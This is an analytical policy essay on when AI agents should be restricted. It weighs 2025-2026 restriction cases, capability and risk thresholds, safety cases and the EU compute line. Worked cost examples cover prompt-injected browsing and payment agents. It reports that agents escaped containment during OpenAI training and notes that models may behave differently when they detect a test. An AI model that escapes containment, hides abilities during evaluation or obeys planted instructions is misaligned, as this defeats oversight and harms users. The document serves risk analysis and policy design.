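Earlier guidance from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain was blunter. It advised organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks, deny them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and introduce them gradually, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) likewise supports using agents for repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work. Such advice assumes that something will eventually go wrong with an agent that has broad access, so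 organisations can follow it without estimating the risk.

### Who restricts, how widely and for how long

Only developers have restricted models on hazard alone, and they did so before releasing them to the public. This makes sense because they could measure exposure only by letting people use the model. The developer also bears much of the loss from waiting and can change its mind without asking anyone. But outsiders have to trust the developer's tests or wait for a review like Epoch AI's.

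Employers and their advisers have assumed exposure to the hazard. Gartner's advice covered a whole class of product, but only in companies that chose to follow it, and China's limits covered one agent in state offices. Neither sought to stop the general public from using an agent.

The broad restrictions with known end dates were short. Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from general use for about two months, and OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks in one case and eleven days in the other. The measures developers kept were narrow, such as training without the live internet. Developers give up less by keeping a narrow measure, so they have less reason to lift it.

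No government has banned an agent because of harm it had already done. Such harm led to a duty to report in the United States and to pauses and tighter containment at the companies responsible. The harshest government measure, the order of June 12, was based on a suspicion about who had access to a model. Stronger evidence has therefore not led to harsher restrictions. However, the two American measures addressed different dangers, and officials would worry much more about a foreign power having a hacking tool than about false visa applications.

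These are only a few prominent cases, and some companies block agents without announcing it. The harms so far have also been small, so these cases are a poor guide to what governments would do after a large one.

| Case | Restriction | Main evidence | Exceptions | What followed | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, December 2025 | Advice to companies to block AI browsers | Demonstrated attacks; likely errors and data leaks | Left to each company's tolerance for risk | Critics called for assessing each service | Hazard with presumed exposure |
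| China, March 2026 | Warnings against OpenClaw on state bodies' and banks' office devices | Its broad access to files and outside communication | Other users, under security guidelines | Plans to test standards for agents | Hazard with presumed exposure |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview withheld from the public | Tests of hacking ability | Selected organisations securing their software | General release of Fable 5 in June, with safeguards | Hazard alone |
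| US government, June 2026 | Mythos and Fable 5 limited to US citizens | Suspected access by a China-linked group | US citizens, until Anthropic took both models offline | Protests from defenders; new versions by November | Hazard with presumed exposure |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Slower release of Astra; two-week pause in some training | Preliminary tests of Astra; the Hugging Face break-in | Other training | A second escape in September; later version in use by November | Hazard alone, and harm already done |
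| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its top models paused | An agent's escape to a public chatbot service | Less capable models | Frontier training without live internet | Harm already done (a near miss) |
| US government, October 2026 | Duty to report and repair incidents | False visa applications | None stated, but no stated penalties either | Calls for hacking-capable models to be offline by default | Harm already done (slight) |
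| Four UK regulators, November 2026 | None new; expectations under existing law | Expected growth in personal agents | Activities that existing law doesn't cover | FCA warning that developers may need a licence | Hazard with presumed exposure |
| Canada, December 2026 | Voluntary advice on limiting agents' access | Each organisation's own assessment | Organisations adapt it to their own risk | Too recent to judge | Estimated risk, left to each organisation |

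## When a demonstrated attack is enough to justify a restriction

A working attack on an AI agent, or by one, justifies a restriction only in combination with other facts. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The weakness belongs to the agent's design, and nobody will patch it soon.
2. Exposure is wide, or nobody can control it.
3. The possible harm is severe or irreversible.
4. No narrower measure would do.
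5. The restriction costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

A proof of concept supports some of these much better than others.

| Premise | What a proof of concept can show | Other evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The weakness exists in this version | Successes across many models and after attempted fixes, and an explanation of the cause |
| Exposure | A route that an attacker could use | Counts of hostile inputs, and records of who uses the agent and how |
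| Severity | What the agent did with the permissions it had in the test | The permissions real users grant, and whether victims can recover |
| No narrower measure | Nothing, unless the researchers repeat the attack with that measure in place | Tests of each serious alternative |
| Cost | Nothing | The value of the agent's work, and an estimate of the harm |

The premises don't all have to be certain. Suppose a regulator is 80% sure of each of the first three, and they are independent. The chance that all three hold is about 51% (0.8³). If serious harm would follow whenever they hold, the chance of harm is far above the 4% at which a $2 million restriction was worth imposing to prevent a $50 million loss.

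The premise about design mostly affects how long a restriction should last. If the developer can fix a flaw in a month, restricting the agent for that month may still make sense. The premise about narrower measures is easier to test for agents than for asbestos, where judges expected the EPA to work out the effects of every milder rule. A researcher who has hijacked an agent can add an approval step or remove a permission and run the same attack again.

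Proposed rules for AI differ mainly in which premises someone must prove and which a regulator or company may presume.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. A finding of hazard is enough to trigger it, as with the EU's pesticide cut-offs. But a pesticide that meets a cut-off normally comes off the market, while a developer can usually release a model that crosses a capability threshold once the safeguards are in place.

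These thresholds are now the most common kind for hacking ability, according to a report on cyber risks by the Frontier Model Forum. Most of its member companies check whether a model greatly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or whether it can carry out whole attacks by itself. The companies write of "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum admits that they still have to judge for themselves what those words mean.

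*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the more basic criticism that companies setting capability thresholds seem to consider mostly whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely it is to do so. Such a threshold can be too strict if criminals can't get hold of the model, if their targets are well defended, or if the ability helps people less in practice than in a test. A trial in biology gives some idea of how large that last difference can be.

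### What 153 novices did with AI in a laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks.

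| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |

AI had looked far more useful in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI models from about the same time as those in the laboratory study were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. But answering a question correctly isn't the same as finishing a laboratory procedure, so a model could cross a threshold based on questions without giving novices much help in the laboratory.

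The laboratory trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so a regulator couldn't use this evidence to prove that AI helps novices, nor could a developer use it to prove that AI doesn't double their chances.

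Bengio and colleagues report that several companies chose to add extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

The trial is also out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reread the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis of one core task, only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group counted as having requested the right materials succeeded, which suggests they lacked practical skill. But only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and up to 41% of those succeeded. Many of the others had failed at a step that needed no laboratory skill, and the models had often given them wrong advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

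So the trial is good evidence that a test score can exaggerate how much a model helps people, but weak evidence about current models. The difference between tests and practice may also be smaller for hacking than for biology, because an agent with a command line can run the commands itself, whereas a novice has to carry out a model's laboratory advice by hand.

### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, say that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how much an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause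 a given amount of economic damage.

A risk threshold has clear advantages over a capability threshold. It is defined in terms of the harm itself, and a government can use the same scale for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because the company sets the limit before it sees the estimate, it can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

A company that wants to release its model can adjust the risk estimate. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and reasonable experts put the risk anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The company will find an expert whose figure is low enough. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide such cases. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.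 The Frontier Model Forum also considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably.

Other industries don't provide a ready-made limit either. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

Unreliable risk estimates are most problematic for catastrophes. A company whose office agents receive emails with malicious instructions every week can count how often the agents follow them, so a risk threshold for stolen payments could work now.

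### Intolerable risks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends thresholds that are "good, not perfect", err on the side of safety when data are scarce, and leave a margin for mistakes.

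That margin serves the same purpose as the toxicologist's uncertainty factor. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a test that the developer runs every three months, and scores rise by up to 10 points between tests. With a limit of 80, a model that scores 79 today could reach 89 before the next test. A limit of 70 would give the developer time to react. But toxicologists base their factor on decades of animal studies, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

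Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks broadly, including severe harm to public safety but also inequality, economic loss and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". Nearly everyone would find it intolerable for a model to help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but people disagree about which changes in social norms are unwelcome, and many would accept some economic loss in return for large benefits. The concept of intolerable risk works best when it is confined to catastrophes, where the argument for strong precaution is also most convincing.

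### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a specified way if a model reaches a threshold. For example, a developer might promise to limit access to vetted organisations if its model can break into well-defended networks unaided. This lets the developer prepare safeguards in advance and avoid restricting a model because of an ability that may never appear.

A conditional promise works only if someone notices that the condition has been met and the company then keeps the promise. A test can miss an ability in a model that can distinguish the test from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most measures of this kind are still voluntary. A company can rewrite its own framework when keeping the promise becomes expensive.

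A partial remedy is to add conditions that outsiders can observe, such as a confirmed break-in or the sale of stolen access to the model. A regulator can also write the commitment into a licence or a law, so that the company can't change it alone.

### Safety cases

A safety case, which OpenAI has proposed for training runs, requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that the agent is safe enough for a particular use. A regulator then no longer has to establish the five premises to justify a restriction. The developer could make its case by showing that the weakness is gone, that hostile input can't reach the agent, or that the agent can't do much damage even if somebody hijacks it.

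Showing that the weakness is gone is the hardest of these. By the same arithmetic as for rats and tumours, a developer would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to claim that an attack works less than once in 1,000. Even then, the result would cover only attackers like the ones in the test, and CAISI's new attacks did far better than the standard ones. A developer can make a better case by limiting permissions, because an agent with no access to money can't pay a criminal, whatever his email says.

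The main worry about safety cases is that the company seeking approval also writes the argument and selects the evidence. A long, well-organised document can still leave out the most important danger. Koessler and colleagues see safety cases as a way for regulators to examine a company's reasoning, but they expect that regulators may have to make their own risk estimates.

### The EU's computing-power line

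Under the European Union's AI Act, if a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and classed as posing systemic risk. The provider can overturn this presumption with evidence. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official guidelines, notes that the burden of doing so falls on the provider.

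The presumption requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it does not ban the model. In Casper and colleagues' terms, these duties are mostly process regulation, which needs less evidence than a limit on what the model may do.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took a model 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, well below the regulatory threshold. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Harmless models can also cross the threshold simply because they are large. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model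 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and governments.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with technology. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent, which partly makes up for the models the threshold misses.

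The rules became enforceable on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and they will have a great deal of evidence to check if tens of providers contest the presumption at once.

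Companies can follow the Commission's code of practice, but this doesn't entitle them to a presumption that they comply with the law. Only following official technical standards does, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service has since updated.

The training compute threshold is a reasonable filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only for that. It is much less useful for deciding what an agent may do, because the same model, trained with the same computing power, can summarise public web pages for one customer and pay invoices for another.

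### An agent that only reads public pages

Imagine an agent that opens public web pages and writes summaries for its user. It has no passwords, no private files and no way to send messages or buy anything. Researchers show that hidden text on a page can make it write a false summary.

The weakness is part of the design, since nobody knows how to make models ignore planted text every time. The agent is also widely exposed, because it may read any page on the web. But the argument for restricting it fails on severity, because this agent can't carry out a dangerous instruction. The earlier estimate put the expected loss from random browsing at about 7 cents per agent a year, and it assumed that one agent in five could. If the user had to approve even one extra request a year, at 30 seconds and $60 an hour, the approval would cost 50 cents, or about seven years of that expected loss.

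The evidence therefore doesn't support restricting the agent beyond its existing limits. Those should stay as long as models remain vulnerable to prompt injection. In particular, the user shouldn't paste secrets into the conversation, because a hijacked agent could leak them through the web addresses it requests.

The company should reconsider as soon as somebody gives the agent a new permission or connects its summaries to a system that acts on them automatically, such as a share-trading program. Evidence that planted text was changing what people buy or which medicines they take would also justify tighter rules, perhaps starting with requiring the agent to show the source of each claim.

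Someone who counts only financial losses would stop there, but someone who cares about the quality of public information might want that requirement now, because one planted claim could reach a million readers through a million agents, even if no reader loses money. More data on losses wouldn't settle that disagreement.

### An office agent that can send email and make payments

Suppose a company's agent reads all incoming mail, searches the inbox, replies to customers and pays invoices of up to $20,000. In a test, a researcher's email causes the agent to pay a false invoice in 2 of 100 attempts.

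Anyone can email the agent, so exposure is hard to control, though the company can measure it. Say that 50 such emails arrive each year, and that each success costs the full $20,000. The expected loss is

50 × 2% × $20,000 = $20,000 a year

If the agent saves an employee five hours a week, worth $15,000 a year, banning it would cost less than the fraud it prevents. The premise about cost holds. But an employee could instead approve each payment to a new recipient. With ten such payments a week, at a minute each, this would cost about $520 a year. If it stopped 90% of the fraud, it would be much the better choice:

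| Measure | Fraud prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the agent | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| Approve payments to new recipients | $18,000 | $520 | $17,480 |

The demonstration alone is enough to justify requiring approval for new recipients immediately, because approval takes so little effort. It does not justify a ban, because the approval requirement is narrower and works better. The company should then count the hostile emails and review the approval rule every three months.

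If the company finds only one such email a year, the expected loss falls to $400 and approval no longer pays for itself. The company could then require approval only for large sums. To check whether approvals work, it could send its own staff fake invoices. A ban would become the better option only if staff approved nearly three quarters of them, but a much lower failure rate would be reason enough to reduce the payment limit.

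Requiring approval for payments doesn't protect the emails in the inbox. A hijacked agent could still send customers' details to a stranger, so the agent should also need approval before it emails a new address. Some risk would remain even then, partly for customers who never chose to use the agent. A company that adds up everyone's gains and losses might accept that risk if the agent makes its service faster and cheaper, but one that thinks it wrong to expose customers to a new danger without their consent would not give the agent access to their records until they agreed, even if the expected loss were small.

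### An agent that can break into critical systems

In the last case, a developer discovers before release that its new agent, which nobody has misused, can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids and exploit them without help.

Companies would not all treat this result the same way. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of thresholds, OpenAI's "Critical" level can require working exploits for many well-defended critical systems, so a model that had broken into only one or two might fall short. The same model would more easily meet Anthropic's threshold, which covers the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks.

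The demonstration establishes more here than in the office case. The danger comes from the agent's skill, which the developer can't remove without also taking it away from defenders. The harm could be severe and, if hospital patients died, irreversible. But the test doesn't show how many criminals would get access, or how much more damage they would do than with their existing tools.

A complete ban would fail the test of narrower measures, because defenders need the agent to find flaws before criminals do. The evidence supports giving the agent only to vetted organisations at first, with monitoring, and keeping test versions off the live internet. It also supports not publishing the model for download, because a developer can close a customer's account but can't recall downloaded copies.

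Whether to delay general release as well is a closer question. Suppose a six-month delay costs honest users $40 million, and the feared attack would cost $10 billion. The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of such an attack during those months by 0.4 percentage points:

$40 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.4%

If experts' estimates run from 0.05 to 2.5 points, the expected harm lies between $5 million and $250 million, and the evidence isn't enough to settle whether to delay the release. Two governments could agree about every fact and still decide differently. One that acts on its best estimate of 0.2 points would allow the release, while one that gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome when probabilities are this unreliable would insist on the delay.

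Any delay should end after six months unless someone presents new evidence for extending it, because a delay loses its value once competitors release models with similar skills. The developer could lift the restriction earlier if defenders have fixed the flaws the agent found, outside testers have failed to get past the agent's safeguards, or equally capable models are already available to everyone.

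Researchers could also run a controlled trial in which people attack copies of real systems, some with the agent and some without. The trial would need more participants or easier tasks than the biology trial had, or researchers might again be unable to tell a large effect from none.

Stolen access, a break-in outside a test or a reliable way around the safeguards would justify tightening the restriction, for example by suspending outside access until the developer fixes the problem. Suspension would also cut off defenders, so if the developer can isolate the accounts or abilities involved, it should suspend only those.
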